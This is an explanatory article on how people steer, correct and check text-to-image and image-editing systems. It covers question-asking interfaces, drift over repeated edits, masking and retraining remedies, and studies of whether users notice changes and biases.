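Prompts leave much open, as anyone who has tried several seeds with one prompt has seen. Most generators fill the gaps without the user's input, though a few, such as reComposer, display a plan. The argument also depends on the claim that people stay close to a polished picture, which has too little support. Wang and Pushkarna cite general research on anchoring, but they didn't compare people who had seen a picture with people who hadn't.

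The argument also assumes that people already had wishes for the picture to displace. That fits the artist with the round-faced character, but if Ines had no preference about the viewpoint until she saw it, the model gave her a new wish rather than displacing an existing one.

The last step is the most doubtful, because the model also produces the assumptions people see before the picture. If Ines types "a fox on a bicycle" and the system proposes a park, a basket and a sunset, she may correct the sunset and never think of a wet street. A list may influence her less than a finished picture would, but that needs testing.

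Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't rule out showing pictures early. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest rough, abstract or partly finished ones, because earlier research found that such examples cause less fixation. With a rough picture, the designer who missed having something to look at would have it, and the details would stay open.

### How a system chooses what to ask

A system can find out what someone wants before it draws by asking questions, a process known as elicitation. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by how much its answer should improve the result:

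value of a question = expected score after the answer − expected score without it

Suppose a system thinks Ines is equally likely to want a low or a high viewpoint. A correct guess would give her a poster worth 9 points and a wrong guess would give her one worth 5, so guessing gives her 7 on average. If the system asks and she answers, she gets 9, so the question is worth 2 points. If the system is already 90% sure, guessing gives her 8.6 on average and the question is worth only 0.4. Asking about the colour of the saddle might be worth 0.1, which is less than the trouble of answering.

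The value also depends on what the picture is for. M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family having breakfast. If it is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food.

The formula assumes that Ines's answer reveals what she wants without changing it. If the question makes her care about the viewpoint, the two expected scores are measured against different wishes, and subtracting one from the other fails for the same reason as it did with the heron.

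An earlier system, described in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), stores its guesses in a belief graph, a diagram of the things in the picture, their properties and their relationships. It tracks how uncertain it is about each part and asks questions to reduce that uncertainty. Given "a rabbit near a cat", it might ask what kind of rabbit the person wants. The person can answer or edit the graph directly, and the system then updates its guesses and chooses the next question.

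### Adaptive Prompt Elicitation

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* describes APE, a system that asks people questions about the image they want and offers pictures as answers. If someone types "an app icon for hiking", it might ask what the main element should be and show pictures of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The person clicks on one or chooses "Other" and types an answer. APE adds the answer to a visible list of requirements, which the person can edit, and turns the list into a prompt when they ask for an image.

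To choose a question, a language model first proposes features that the person hasn't specified, with several options for each. It then imagines complete pictures that someone who gave these requirements might want. From these, APE estimates the probability p of each option and how much the feature matters. It asks the question with the highest priority:

priority = importance × uncertainty, where uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

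Ines has already asked for a linocut, so the uncertainty about style is 0 and there is no reason to ask about it. Two equally likely viewpoints give an uncertainty of 1, so with an importance of 0.8 the priority is 0.8. Four equally likely saddle colours give an uncertainty of 2, but with an importance of 0.1 the priority is only 0.2, so APE asks about the viewpoint. It uses the same seed for all the example pictures in a question, so that they differ mainly in the feature it is asking about.

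The researchers first tested APE with a language model answering its questions in place of a person. On a set of professional design tasks, the average DreamSim score, which measured how similar the final pictures were to reference images, was 0.554 with the original prompts, 0.611 when a language model asked whatever questions it thought best, and 0.621 with APE's formula. So about 85% of the gain came from asking questions at all, and the formula's extra gain was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

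They then gave 128 people a type of task, such as a logo or a dream bedroom, and let them choose the idea. Half used APE and half rewrote prompts by hand, for up to 15 minutes. Each person rated how well the system had helped them get what they had in mind. Total scores averaged 21.84 out of 28 with APE and 18.23 without it. People with APE also needed fewer attempts to get a satisfactory picture, averaging 4.88 against 8.06.

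These ratings can't show whether APE revealed preferences that participants already had or created new ones. One participant asked for a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed, big windows and plenty of light. After six rounds, the prompt had grown from 21 words to 160 and included pastel murals, pop art, glossy white furniture and lights under the bed. The researchers describe this as the participant discovering preferences. But if the participant had seen other options, they might have chosen oak panels and tartan and been just as pleased.

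The researchers acknowledge that APE assumes people already have preferences, even if they can't express them, and that other methods may suit open-ended exploration better. Yet some participants said APE's questions helped them explore. One hadn't thought about lighting until APE asked about it, and then "definitely had a preference".

### Proactive Co-Creator

Wang and Pushkarna's system, Proactive Co-Creator, extends the belief graphs of Hahn and colleagues. For the prompt "a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends", the system draws a diagram of the scene. Solid borders mark what the person mentioned, such as the cat, and dashed borders mark what the model assumed, such as a patio. The person can remove the patio, choose the cat's breed or change how the animals relate to each other.

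The system also asks three questions at a time, with three to five options each and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the model. A separate panel has settings for the whole picture, such as lighting and camera angle. The person can set how freely the model adds things. At the low setting it sticks to what they wrote, and at the high setting it might add a disco ball. The system then combines these choices into a new prompt, which the person can compare with the original before the model generates the image.

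Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the system for 30 minutes each. Five worked in AI research or engineering, and there was no control group. Afterwards they rated its effect on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. These are the averages:

- sense of agency, or feeling in control: 4.09
- control over the process: 3.89
- ownership, the feeling that the work is one's own: 3.22
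- authorship, the willingness to claim public credit: 2.75

People who feel that they directed the work may still be reluctant to claim credit for it, but there are too few ratings to support a stronger conclusion. Participants were split evenly between strong and weak feelings of ownership, so almost none of them were close to the average rating of 3.22.

All eight participants said that the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools. They made this comparison from memory. The researchers had also told them before the questionnaire that the study was about the system's effect on agency, which may have raised their ratings. Another reason may be that the questions are useful even to someone who dislikes the rest of the system. The designer who missed being able to look at a picture also said the questions had shown him things he hadn't thought through.

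One participant said she felt little ownership because she had explored without an idea of her own. Wang and Pushkarna hypothesize, for later research to test, that intervening before generation will strengthen ownership more when people arrive with a goal than when they arrive without one.

### What questions cost, and where they lead

Answering questions takes effort that a count of finished pictures doesn't measure. The 64 people who used APE answered 676 questions, an average of about 10.6 each, and needed about three fewer pictures than the other group. They rated 53% of the questions as useful. Some found the sequence long or wanted to skip a question. The two groups' scores on a standard workload questionnaire didn't differ significantly, so answering questions may have replaced the work of rewriting prompts rather than added to it.

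Asking better questions can reduce how many are needed but make each one harder to answer. M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask questions by rewarding it for the missing details it recovered from simulated users. In 456 rounds, 76 people then described reference images to either the trained model or the untrained one. They could stop answering whenever they liked and saw no generated picture until the end.

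People answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the whole exchange contained more text (267 words against 195). Rounds with the trained model were still shorter, at 440 seconds against 534, and the final pictures were closer to the reference. Everyone in this study answered questions, so it can't show whether questions work better than looking at a picture and revising the prompt. Everyone also had a fixed goal on the screen, and the researchers say that further experiments are needed to study changing preferences.

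A more serious objection is that the system's options can steer the person. One participant in the Proactive Co-Creator study felt no ownership of the final product because the system had offered choices at every step, and by the end didn't know whether it was what they had originally wanted. Two people who used HAICo felt less agency than with ChatGPT because they were choosing among the system's ideas, although two others felt more in control.

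People who are offered a set of options rarely ask for something else. In the APE study, participants chose "Other" for only 4.6% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 never used it. The options may have covered what most of them wanted, but clicking on a picture is also easier than typing, and a person with no firm preference has little reason to type. Each option in APE is also a finished-looking picture, so a method meant to find out what people want could cause some of the anchoring that early intervention is meant to prevent.

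### What a controlled comparison would have to measure

Wang and Pushkarna call for a controlled comparison with the usual method of generating a picture and then revising it. A useful version would randomly assign people to answer questions before their first picture, answer the same questions after it, or revise the picture freely, with the same image model and total time for all three groups. If the first group did better than the second, the timing of the questions would matter. If both did equally well and better than the third, the questions would help regardless of when people answered them.

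Some participants should arrive with a definite picture in mind and others with only a topic. Before seeing anything from the system, everyone would describe or sketch what they want and say how settled it is. For people with a settled goal, a fair test is whether the final picture matches that record. For the others, researchers could count the different ideas each person considered and measure how much the final picture differs from the first. Someone may love the first picture, so a large difference isn't good in itself. People should therefore also choose between their final picture and some alternatives a week later.

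The researchers would have to vary the options at random to detect steering. Suppose half the people designing a bedroom are offered pastel murals, the other half are offered oak panels, and everyone can type something else. If many in each group finish with what they were offered and say they wanted it all along, the options have shaped their wishes, or at least their reports of them. Satisfaction ratings alone wouldn't reveal this, because both groups could be equally happy.

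The study would also need to time everything, including reading the questions and comparing the example pictures, and have participants rate agency and ownership separately. If ratings vary as much as they did among the eight users of Proactive Co-Creator, the study would need about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in agency, and about 140 per group for the same difference in ownership.

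## Correction: changing one thing and keeping the rest

Once Ines has a poster she likes, most of what she wants is already in the picture, so she no longer has to describe it. The fox leans into the bend, the sky is empty and the cut marks look like her own. But the street lamps came out white, and she wants them amber.

Her correction succeeds if the lamps turn amber and nothing else changes. Both conditions are needed, because an editor could meet the second by returning the same poster, or the first by drawing a new poster with amber lamps. The second condition needs some leeway, since the lamps' reflections on the wet street should change with them, but the fox's expression shouldn't.

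In *Agent Banana*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored models separately on following instructions and on leaving other objects as they were, across 96 editing sessions of three instructions each. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 was slightly better than Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, at following instructions (0.88 versus 0.85 out of 1), but clearly worse at leaving other objects as they were (0.73 versus 0.81).

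### Why the rest of the picture changes

An instruction editor doesn't touch up the lamps the way a person with a brush would. The details vary between products, but a typical edit goes like this:

1. The software encodes the whole poster in compressed form, which loses some fine detail.
2. The network starts from noise and generates a complete new picture, guided by the encoded poster and the instruction.
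3. The decoder turns the result into pixels.
4. The next instruction applies to this new picture, with whatever errors it contains.

The fox remains because the network redraws it from the encoded poster; none of these steps copies the old pixels. Where the encoding has lost detail, the network fills the gap with whatever was common in its training images, so Ines's uneven cut marks may come out smoother and more regular.

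Image editing models can alter a picture even when asked to change nothing. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, repeatedly gave editing models the instruction "Make everything unchanged", and the picture drifted measurably at every turn. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, made five real edits with FLUX.2 Klein and followed each with two requests to "keep the image as is". Over the 15 steps, ten of which asked for no change, an animal's fur lost its fine texture and the colours shifted strongly.

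Zhao and colleagues blame the training, in which the picture to edit is always clean. After the first edit, users are giving the model its own output, with small errors that the training never covered. In *FreqEdit*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2025) blame lost detail. They smoothed the fine texture of some source pictures once, before any editing, and artificially sharpened the edges of others. Both treatments made the damage appear much sooner, with subjects deformed by the third edit. As detail disappeared, the models fell back on typical images, such as faces of average size looking straight ahead.

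The filtering experiment fits both explanations, since a filtered photograph has lost detail and is also unlike a clean training picture. But lost detail is probably not the whole cause. Zhao and colleagues tested three models with FreqEdit, a method that restores fine detail during each edit, and it generally made long sequences of edits worse.

Small losses add up over repeated edits. Suppose each edit preserves 97% of the detail that Ines wants to keep. After ten edits, 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, is left. To have 90% left, each edit would have to preserve about 99%. Real losses may not compound at a constant rate. They could slow down, because the model can't smooth away the same cut marks twice, or speed up, because a damaged picture may make the next edit worse.

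In at least one case, edits failed much more often later in a session. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 sessions of ten edits and counted how many sessions were still free of failures after each edit. An edit failed if it didn't follow the instruction or wasn't consistent with the picture before it. With Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, 98% of sessions were free of failures after three edits. If edits had kept failing at that rate, about 93% of sessions would have been free of failures after all ten, but only 3% were.

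Drift also depends on how much of the image the edits have to preserve. Dorfman and colleagues found that quality could hold up over long sequences when the edits repeatedly replaced both the subject and the background. They think this is because the model was generating new content instead of preserving old details.

### How far pictures drift

Liao and colleagues tested FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image and found that quality was reliable for about five successive edits. After that, subjects changed shape, edges became unnaturally sharp, and textures such as skin turned smooth or broke up.

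Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTEdit*, compared 15 models, including one of their own, on 100 sequences of eight edits. An AI judge gave each result two scores out of ten, one for following the latest instruction and one for keeping everything else as it was in the first picture. Two automatic programs also rated visual quality, and their average gave a score out of five. These are the scores for the first and eighth edits:

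| Model | Following the instruction | Keeping the rest | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 → 8.83 | 9.79 → 7.51 | 4.17 → 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 → 7.99 | 9.58 → 6.80 | 4.19 → 4.20 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit (the researchers' own) | 9.74 → 7.45 | 9.54 → 6.42 | 4.23 → 4.33 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 9.02 → 7.11 | 8.72 → 5.81 | 4.22 → 4.17 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.30 → 6.87 | 9.43 → 5.56 | 4.12 → 4.05 |
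| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 → 6.38 | 9.60 → 4.52 | 4.27 → 3.75 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 8.29 → 2.13 | 8.77 → 1.76 | 4.12 → 3.82 |

The first two columns exaggerate how quickly a typical picture gets worse, because the scores mix how far pictures drifted with how often they failed. If either of the judge's scores fell below 6, Chen and colleagues treated the sequence as a failure and gave all later edits zeros. GPT-Image-2's 5.81 could therefore mean that most pictures were mediocre, or that 73 were good, with scores of about 8, and 27 had already failed. The rule makes some sense, because a person who lost the fox at the fourth edit wouldn't care how well the fifth one went.

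GPT-Image-2 did much better in Zhao and colleagues' ten-edit sessions. It completed 96% of them without a failure and Nano Banana Pro completed 91%, while three open models completed between 3% and 15%. The results may differ partly because Zhao and colleagues compared each picture with the one just before it, while Chen and colleagues compared it with the first. If the fox's muzzle gets slightly longer with every edit, each picture can be consistent with the one before it even when the tenth fox no longer looks like the first. The studies also used different judges, pictures and edits, which may explain some of the gap.

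Ye and colleagues describe how an image-editing model can produce one realistic picture after another while the original gradually disappears. They used a common measure of background preservation that compares each picture with the one before. For several models, the score improved over successive edits even though the backgrounds were moving away from the original. They suggest that the model redraws the background in the textures it tends to produce and then has less left to change. If the first edit alters the background by 10 units, the second by 5 and the third by 2, each edit scores better than the last, but the background may now be 17 units from the original.

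They offer this as a hypothesis, and three edits is a short sequence, but the table above shows a similar pattern over eight. GPT-Image-2's score for visual quality hardly moved, while its score for keeping the rest of the image unchanged fell by a third. Someone who looks only at the latest picture may see nothing wrong with it, though these scores don't measure whether people notice drift.

Faces are hard to preserve during editing because a small change can make someone look like a different person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) used a face-recognition program to score how closely edited pictures matched photographs of the real person. A score of 1 means the program represents the two faces identically. Over four edits, the score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 for GPT-Image-2 and from 0.65 to 0.5 for Nano Banana 2.

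Some of that fall may not be drift. The edits included turning the head, adding sunglasses and zooming out, and faces that are small in the frame score lower anyway. Across the benchmark, GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.71 for larger faces and 0.56 for small ones. The researchers work for Phota Labs, whose product addresses this problem by building a profile of a person from several photographs and using it in every edit. With the profile, GPT-Image-2's score started higher and fell less, from 0.79 to 0.7. The profile can be reused without the photographs, so Ren and colleagues say such systems should require the person's consent and let them delete the profile.

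### Confining the edit with a mask

The surest way to protect the rest of the poster is to discard the model's version of it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, combine the pictures before and after an edit, pixel by pixel:

result = m × edited picture + (1 − m) × previous picture

The mask m is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, and it changes gradually near the border. Where m is 0, each pixel keeps exactly its old value, whatever the model drew there. This method blends the original picture with the model's output after generation, so it works with any editor, whereas inpainting tools usually blend the two during generation.

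The researchers tested it on 1,053 edits with hand-drawn masks, using Qwen-Image-Edit. Without the mask, one edit changed a typical pixel outside the masked area by the equivalent of about 25% of the range from black to white. A slight zoom could account for some of that, because it moves every pixel even if the scene looks the same. The main test used pictures 512 pixels wide. On a subset of 160 edits at 1,024 pixels, the size the model handles best, the change was only about 8%.

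With the mask, nothing outside it changed, and the results were more similar to reference pictures of the finished edit (0.85, against 0.67 without it). However, the unedited originals scored 0.87 on the same measure, so a high score is weak evidence that the requested change happened.

Masks have drawbacks. If Ines marks only the lamps, they will turn amber but their reflections will stay white. A mask also can't help when she wants to change the whole scene from night to dawn. And because the model redraws everything, the new patch may not line up with the picture around it. Jiang and colleagues tried an automatic check for visible seams, and it rejected every picture their system had accepted.

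Drawing masks by hand takes time, but software is much less accurate at it. When a program chose the area from the instruction, its masks overlapped poorly with the human ones (0.31, where 1 is a perfect match). When a face or lettering was close to the area (90 edits), a single edit with an automatic mask damaged the face or lettering in 48% of cases.

Agent Banana, built by Ye and colleagues, cuts the target object out of a high-resolution picture, edits it and blends it back in. It also keeps earlier versions, so a person can undo a step. Backgrounds stayed closer to the previous picture than with Nano Banana Pro alone (0.84 against 0.72 on a similarity scale up to 1), but it followed instructions less well (0.85 against 0.91).

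A cruder method, from a model called Emu Edit, needs no mask. It restores every pixel that changed only slightly, on the assumption that the change was unintended. When Dorfman and colleagues used it to remove ten objects one after another from a picture of a garage, it left pale, blocky patches on the wall.

### Going back to the original

Another remedy is to show the model the original picture again at every edit. Dorfman and colleagues tried this with an editor they had trained for long sequences of edits. Its score for keeping the rest of the picture rose from 3.85 to 4.08 out of 5, but its score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80. In one sequence, the third edit turned a blue stool yellow, but by the sixth edit the stool was blue again, as it was in the original.

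Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFlow*, make the compromise adjustable. At each step of generation, their software works out which way to move to rebuild the source picture and which way to move to produce the edit, then blends the two:

step = source step + a × (edit step − source step)

When the setting *a* is 0, the software rebuilds the source image, and when *a* is 1, it ignores the source and follows the edit. SteerFlow keeps the value of *a* low in the early steps, when the layout forms, and raises it later. On 700 test edits with FLUX.1-dev, a version without this anchor to the source matched the new description best but preserved the background worst. With the anchor and an automatic mask, background similarity rose from 65 to 91 out of 100, while the match to the description fell from 26.7 to 25.3 on a different scale.

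Dao and colleagues anchor each edit in a series to the one before it. This keeps earlier changes, so the stool would stay yellow, but the anchor can move away from the original. They claim that drift doesn't build up, but they support this with example pictures, which are weaker evidence than the turn-by-turn scores in the other studies.

### Training on long sequences

If editors drift because they have never trained on their own output, developers can train them on it. Dorfman and colleagues had FLUX.2 Klein make chains of ten edits. At each step, they trained it towards the image that another model would produce from the clean original, given all the instructions so far combined into one. The training took about 4.4 hours on one graphics processor and doesn't slow the editor down.

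The editor was then tested on 252 chains of ten local edits to real photographs. An AI judge's score for keeping the rest of the image unchanged rose from 3.03 to 3.85, while the score for following instructions stayed about the same. Training on chains of five edits produced only about a third of that gain after ten edits.

Zhao and colleagues trained their models on two tasks: reproducing a slightly damaged picture without changing it further, and making an ordinary edit. This raised the share of ten-edit sessions without a failure from 3–15% to 38–52%. Both tasks were necessary. A model trained only on reproduction failed at least once in every ten-edit session. One trained only on editing did well in long sessions but tended to change things the instructions didn't mention.

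Results for such a model depend on the test. Zhao and colleagues' version of FLUX.2 completed 38% of their own ten-edit sessions, and its picture quality rarely collapsed. When Dorfman and colleagues ran the same version on their photographs, it scored 1.29 out of 5 for keeping the rest of the image unchanged, slightly above the untrained model's 1.08. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but their test was also stricter because it compared results with the original photograph.

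Training data can drift too. If developers create example sequences by running an editor repeatedly, the later images contain the faults they hope to remove. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this by having a model draw four stages of a sequence side by side on one large canvas, then cutting the canvas into separate images. After an open editor was trained on 500,000 of their sequences, its score for preserving the rest of the image at the eighth edit rose from 2.41 to 6.42 out of ten. But Ines can't retrain ChatGPT's image model, so she has to wait for OpenAI to do it.

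### Checking each edit before accepting it

Some automated editors produce several candidates and keep the one with the best overall score. A large improvement in the lamps can then outweigh a small change in the fox's face. Suppose the score is progress minus unwanted change. One candidate has 0.6 progress and 0.1 unwanted change, so it scores 0.5. Another has 0.3 progress and no unwanted change, so it scores 0.3. The software keeps the first, even if Ines would never have accepted the new face.

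ConserveEdit tests each candidate picture separately for progress, unwanted change and quality, and the picture has to pass all three tests. If no candidate passes, the software goes back to the previous picture and tries again, for example with a smaller mask. It always measures unwanted change against the original picture. If it compared each edit only with the previous picture and allowed a change of 0.02 each time, the total could reach 0.2 after ten edits.

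The separate tests helped most in the 90 edits near faces and lettering. With automatic masks, they cut damage from 48% of cases to 2%. Jiang and colleagues counted an edit as a success if the software accepted it, the picture changed in the requested direction, and no face or lettering changed. By that standard, ConserveEdit succeeded in 53% of cases, compared with 23% for a single combined score. The combined score also prevented most damage, but by refusing 68% of the edits.

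With hand-drawn masks, ConserveEdit succeeded 83% of the time, only slightly more often than a single masked edit, which succeeded 80% of the time. It can also need eight times as many calls to the image model. With hand-drawn masks, it refused 13% of all 1,053 edits and 55% of requests to remove something, mostly because its automatic test for progress failed to detect good edits. With automatic masks, it refused 41% of all edits.

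### What makers promise

None of the tests described here covers FLUX 3 Image, which Black Forest Labs says leaves everything the user didn't touch exactly where it was. They do cover older models from the company, and FLUX.1 Kontext had one of the steepest declines in the eight-edit comparison, but the newer model may work differently. The claim can be literally true if the software pastes the old pixels back outside the edited box. The measurements above give good reason to doubt it if the software redraws the whole picture and relies on the model to copy the rest well. The claim could also mean only that objects keep their positions.

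OpenAI's promise in September that edits build on one another without degrading image quality is easier to believe, but it is narrower because it doesn't cover whether the content stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' test of an earlier model, GPT-Image-2, visual quality fell by only 0.05 points out of five over eight edits, but the content of the pictures changed.

### What a user can do today

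Ines can avoid most drift with the current model by saving the approved poster as a master copy and making the big changes first, while there is little to protect. If she wants dawn instead of night, she should ask for it before she fixes the lamps, then treat the dawn version as the new master.

For changes in separate places, she can start each edit from the master instead of the latest version. Say she wants amber lamps, a rounder front wheel and a red scarf on the fox. If she makes the three edits in a row, the lamps and everything she wanted to keep go through the model three times. If she makes each edit from the master and pastes only the new lamps, wheel and scarf back into it, those parts go through the model once and the rest never does. For this she needs an image editor with layers, a soft edge on each patch, and a lamp patch large enough to include the reflections.

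Overlapping changes are harder to separate. The user can work out the wording one request at a time, as OpenAI advises, and then apply all the approved requests to the master image in a single edit. The model may miss a request or carry one out differently from before, so the user can make a few attempts and choose the best.

She should also compare the result with the master, not just the previous version. Many image editors have a "difference" mode that subtracts one layer from another. Unchanged pixels appear black, so a faint outline of the fox shows that the model has redrawn it. If she tries this with FLUX 3 Image, it will also show whether everything outside the box stayed the same.

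## Monitoring: what people notice and what they miss

People can correct only the faults they notice, and some faults don't show however carefully they look at the picture. If the fox on Ines's poster has three ears, she will see it straight away. If its muzzle has grown slightly longer since yesterday, she needs yesterday's version beside it to notice. If she makes twelve posters with human riders and every rider is a slim young white man, she can see the pattern only by looking across the posters. And if the chat assistant added "cute and heartwarming" to her prompt before passing it on, she can find out only by reading the new prompt, which the product may not show her.

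### Faults in plain view

Even a fault that people can spot without comparing the picture to anything else can take time to find. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They recognised 72% of the AI pictures after one second, 77% after five and 82% after 20. For 43% of the AI pictures, most people who had one second to look thought they were seeing a real photograph. That share fell to 17% with 20 seconds, and unlimited time didn't lower it further. Someone who generates a picture every few seconds and glances at each will therefore miss some faults that a longer look would reveal.

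Many pictures now have no such fault. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people told AI portraits from real ones with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. But a picture can pass for a photograph and still be wrong for its purpose. Ines already knows that a model drew her fox, but she needs to check whether it is still the fox she approved.

### Changes between versions

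No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice unrequested changes in a picture they are editing. In the closest study, *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) showed 59 people a series of 60 photographs, some untouched and some with one object replaced by AI. The replacement was either small or large, and either plausible or absurd. In one bedroom scene, a cat or a toaster replaced a dog. A webcam tracked participants' gaze as they judged whether AI had modified each picture.

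Participants gave the right answer for 841 of the 1,704 edited pictures (49%), although they had looked at the edited area in 81% of them. They looked more at larger edits, but plausibility affected whether they recognised an edit more than size did. An absurd replacement roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

This is a problem for anyone trying to catch drift, because drift usually produces something plausible, such as a changed face that still looks like a face. The 49% itself is less informative, because someone who randomly labeled half of all the pictures as modified would have scored about the same, and nobody saw the original.

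People may also be unable to tell that a picture has been edited. *CannyEdit* (2025) describes an editing method and a test in which people saw an edited picture beside a real one. The 96 general users picked out the edited picture 49% of the time, and the 41 experts did so 42% of the time. For other editing methods, the rate was between 76% and 89%.

Ines may miss a change even though she has the earlier version, because people are poor at comparing a picture with their memory of another. Psychologists call this change blindness. In a common test, two versions of a photograph alternate with a blank screen between them, and the viewer has to find the object that moved or disappeared. *Sketch-and-test* (2020) used pairs from earlier research, in which viewers took an average of about 5 seconds to find the change in easy pairs and about 60 seconds in difficult ones. Those viewers knew that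 something had changed, while a person who has just asked for amber lamps will probably be looking at the lamps rather than searching for other changes.

The blank screen makes the change hard to spot. Without it, the change flickers and catches the eye. Waiting for a new picture, or scrolling down a chat to reach it, interrupts the view in much the same way. Switching between two versions in the same place avoids this interruption. Some of the people Amin and colleagues interviewed about their slider-based editor already did this, including one who usually toggled between before and after to inspect what AI had done. Comparison also shows when a requested change is missing. In cosmetic-surgery previews tested for *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), FLUX 3 mostly returned the face unchanged when asked for a facelift.

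Looking for something specific helps people notice problems. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, asked four clinically trained readers whether pairs of retinal scans showed the same eye. Some pairs consisted of a real scan and an AI edit meant to show the same eye at a different stage of disease. One method mixed the original scan with noise and redrew it, as Ines could do with her collage. At a setting chosen for realism and successful editing, its edits looked realistic, but the readers more often judged them to show a different eye than the same one. The readers did about as well with edits from the other two methods as with pairs of real scans. They were specialists comparing two pictures to answer a single question, so the result doesn't show whether a casual user would notice such changes.

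People can even fail to notice that something they just chose has been swapped. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI-written answers, and in some rounds the researchers then presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice. Even participants who described the trick afterwards had missed most of the swaps. The experiment used text, and people may remember a picture better than a paragraph.

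### Patterns across many pictures

A change that is minor in one portrait can be serious when it is repeated across a thousand. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three open models edited 84 portraits with 20 requests each, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. None of the requests mentioned skin colour. According to AI judges, the models lightened the skin in 62–71% of the 5,040 results. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black sitters and 44% for white sitters.

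A person in one of the pictures might attribute their lighter face to the lighting. Human raters found less lightening than the AI judges did. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the maximum, the humans gave 500 of the pictures average scores of about 3.2, while the AI judges gave 3.5 to 3.6. The humans may have overlooked slight changes, or the AI judges may have exaggerated them. Both the humans and the AI judges found differences between racial groups.

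It is just as hard to tell from one result that a generator is repeating itself. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Midjourney reused a few default images when it didn't recognise a word. They tested 130 prompts made up of rare names, misspellings, web addresses and Finnish or Tagalog words, and some quite different prompts produced nearly the same image of a woman with a bird on her head. Someone who typed only one of those prompts might have thought the bird was the model's interpretation of the prompt.

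The researchers also showed 48 people pictures beside prompts and asked how satisfied they would be with each picture. One prompt described a woman with a black raven on her head, but the researchers had secretly replaced "raven" with the made-up word "Greagoft" before generating the picture. The result looked almost as if it could include a raven, and people rated it 4.9 out of 7. They gave 4.6 to a picture generated from exactly the prompt they saw, and 2.6 to one where a similar swap caused a more obvious mismatch. The pictures had different subjects, so the small difference between 4.9 and 4.6 means little, but many people were evidently content with a picture that left out part of the request.

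People are more likely to notice a pattern in a batch of images than in a single one. Suppose a generator makes 90% of café owners white, and Ines would expect about half. One picture of a white café owner gives her almost no evidence of a skew. Four in a row would appear 66% of the time with this generator, but only 6% of the time with one that made half of café owners white.

### Ten artists and the stereotypes they expected

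*Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (de Groote and Riccio, International Conference on Computational Creativity, 2026) describes what ten artists did when they met such patterns. The six women and four men came from seven countries and worked in fields such as film, games and design. Each chose a subject they expected an image generator to stereotype or censor, and described their ideal picture before seeing any results. They then made up to ten pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 while thinking aloud, and gave an interview afterwards. Each prompt started a new picture, so they could steer only with words.

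One artist asked for realism, but the model gave her anime pictures of a Japanese girl in a kimono. A request for an AI researcher produced images of polished young white women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. Using the word "Maori" produced images with bare shoulders and skimpy outfits. Gay men kissing were shown nude, with magazine-style bodies, while straight couples were clothed.

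The artists tried several ways round this:

- Avoiding the word that triggered the stereotype. "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" got rid of the anime style that "kimono" had brought, though the artist thought the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese.
- Adding detail. One artist expected southern Italy to come out looking like Tuscany, and avoided it by describing wind farms, humid heat and a few scattered houses.
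- Ruling things out. "No white person" and "no glasses" didn't work for the AI researcher.
- Changing the setting. "Fully clothed" failed to dress a gay man, but putting him in the mountains in winter succeeded.

Sometimes a correction brought in another stereotype. When the artist with the AI researcher added "Japanese" to the prompt, the bright office turned dark, which she connected with the cliché of Japanese overwork. Another artist asked for a tired café owner and varied only the woman's description. The blonde women tended to smile and pose despite the prompt, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and busy. Each picture looked plausible on its own, and the serious ones followed the prompt better, so she could see the difference only when she put them side by side.

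De Groote and Riccio call these "secondary biases". The clearest cases come from two of the ten artists, so the study doesn't establish how often they happen. The dark office could also be a chance result of the noise, and the artist would have needed several pictures from each prompt to find out. The study also can't show how common the original stereotypes are, since the artists picked subjects they expected the generator to get wrong.

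Whether someone notices a fault can depend on who is looking. A Pakistani film-maker wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure. He avoided the word "prophet" because he feared getting a caricature, and instead described a silhouette on a dune, holding a camel's reins. In one result, the man held the camel's head in his hands. The film-maker saw a possible allusion to the battle of Karbala that could offend religious viewers, while many people would see a drawing error.

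### Rewritten prompts and filters

The artists could see what they had typed, but in many products a language model rewrites the prompt before the image generator uses it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example from DALL-E 3, which Microsoft retired in March 2026. The rewrite expanded the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" from six words to 86 and added a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers couldn't turn the rewriting off, though the software returned the new text along with the picture.

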